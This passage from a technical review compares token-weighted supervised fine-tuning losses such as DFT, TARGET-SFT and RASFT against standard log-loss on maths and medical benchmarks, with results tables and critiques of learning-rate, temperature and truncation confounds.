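| DeepSeek-R1 traces, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.9 | 19.7 | 39.0 | 25.3 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 traces, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 15.8 | 40.6 | 32.2 | 47.4 | 49.5 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 22.6 | 47.4 | 38.6 | 41.9 | 47.7 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.5 | 40.4 | 47.4 | 50.2 | 52.7 |

The method does well both where log-loss beats the probability loss and where log-loss does worse, as we would expect if it had better information about each token. Some details weaken the comparison, though. In the fourth row, Xie and colleagues sampled from the distilled and TARGET-SFT models at temperature 0.7, with the least likely tokens cut off, while the standard setting for the other losses was temperature 1. They also chose η from three values, and the 38.1 in the first row is the best result (the other two values gave 34.3 and 35.2).

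A constant weight did nearly as well as one that varied by token. With the 1.5B model on the DeepSeek-R1 traces, replacing the weight 1 − p with a fixed 0.5 gave 39.1, only two points below the full method. Fixed weights of 0.2 and 1 gave 28.5 and 31.8. So the right overall amount of teacher influence mattered much more than varying it from token to token. Xie and colleagues didn't compare against training on solutions that the teacher wrote itself, so it's also unclear how much of the gain comes from better targets and how much from access to a more capable model.

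### Checking against the model's own attempts

A developer with an answer checker has another source of information. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RASFT*, sample several solutions from the model and compute the pass rate ζ for each problem. They then train on the given solution together with the model's own correct ones. The given solution's weight, before they rescale the weights to sum to 1, is

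$$W = W_{\min}+(1-\zeta)\,(W_{\max}-W_{\min}),$$

so it counts for less on problems the model already solves. After training on 10,000 NuminaMath solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 13.5 percent with log-loss, 24.2 with DFT and 27.7 with this method. Without the model's own solutions, the score fell to 25.1. On the 7B model the advantage over DFT was only 0.3 points.

Miao and colleagues measure the pass rate for each problem as a whole, and within each solution they still multiply every token's weight by its probability. When the model fails every attempt at a problem, the given solution gets full weight, but a decisive step with a probability of 0.01 still contributes almost nothing.

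Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, use the answer check to choose which tokens to train on. They replace a single token with an alternative and see whether the solution still reaches the correct answer. The loss includes only tokens for which every alternative they try leads to a wrong answer.

This test would sort the tokens in the apple solution well. Replacing "Altogether" with "First" leaves the answer at 7, and so does replacing the false "13" with "12", so the test would drop both tokens. Replacing the "12" on the next line with "13" would probably lead to 13 − 5 = 8, so the test would keep that token. The test works here because when a solution with a false step passes the answer check, the answer usually doesn't depend on that step. It can fail when none of the alternatives is right, since a false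 token would then look necessary. It also takes a lot of compute. With three alternatives per token and a new continuation for each, a 6,000-token trace would need 18,000 continuations.

### Long traces, tuned baselines and weak priors

Most of the large gains come from conditions that favour these methods. The maths experiments truncated training sequences at 2,048 tokens for anchored fine-tuning and RASFT, and at 3,072 for TARGET-SFT. The DeepSeek-R1 traces in the table above are the ones short enough to fit. All three studies sampled maths answers at temperature 1 in their main comparisons, and all three methods keep the factor p, which sharpens the model.

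They also used the same learning rate for log-loss as for the other losses, which on maths was 5 × 10⁻⁵ in each case. Xie and colleagues used that rate on medicine too, where log-loss lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 48.5 to 40.4. Li, Qiu and colleagues used a rate 25 times lower to train a 7B model on general instructions. Log-loss has larger gradients on surprising tokens than the other losses do, so a rate chosen for one of them may be too high for log-loss. Some of the harm that these methods prevent may therefore come from the learning rate.

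Two of the studies used DeepSeek-R1 traces of up to about 8,000 tokens. The first column below adds more methods from the comparison by Wang, Gu and colleagues, which used 46,000 problems. The other columns are from Liu, Sun and colleagues, who trained on 3,000 problems to prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one attempt | Qwen3-4B, one attempt | Qwen3-4B, any of 32 |
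|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before fine-tuning | 21.2 | 29.7 | 55.8 |
| Log-loss | 48.5 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| DFT | 48.4 | 35.5 | 59.7 |
| Log-loss with an anchor | 46.6 | – | – |
| Proximal fine-tuning | 50.3 | 38.6 | 57.4 |
| Entropy-guided copy of the model | 51.0 | – | – |
| Entropy and KL mask | – | 41.7 | 68.4 |

On these traces, the best method beats log-loss on single attempts by only 2.5 points in one study and 0.7 in the other. The gain over 32 attempts is larger, at 5.1 points, and matters more if reinforcement learning follows. Proximal fine-tuning beats log-loss in one study but not in the other. It limits the speed of learning, so it may need more than 3,000 examples, but the two studies also used different base models. Some of these methods doubled accuracy on short solutions, but none did so on these traces, which fits what Yu, Liang and colleagues found for the probability loss.

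Improving the data may be simpler than changing the loss. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that models trained with unmodified log-loss generalise well when the training set has varied prompts and written-out reasoning, and argues that better-designed data can close much of the gap that other papers attribute to the loss.

Weak priors remain the least tested condition. The medical experiments come closest, but the anchored, proximal, entropy-based and teacher-guided methods have yet to be tested on something like the letter puzzles, where the base model has almost no relevant knowledge. A teacher from the same family would probably have little more, and an anchor would hold the model to predictions that are nearly all wrong. The adaptive version of log-loss that succeeded on those puzzles reduces the weight only where the model is confident, so surprising tokens kept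 most of their influence on training while the model was still uncertain.
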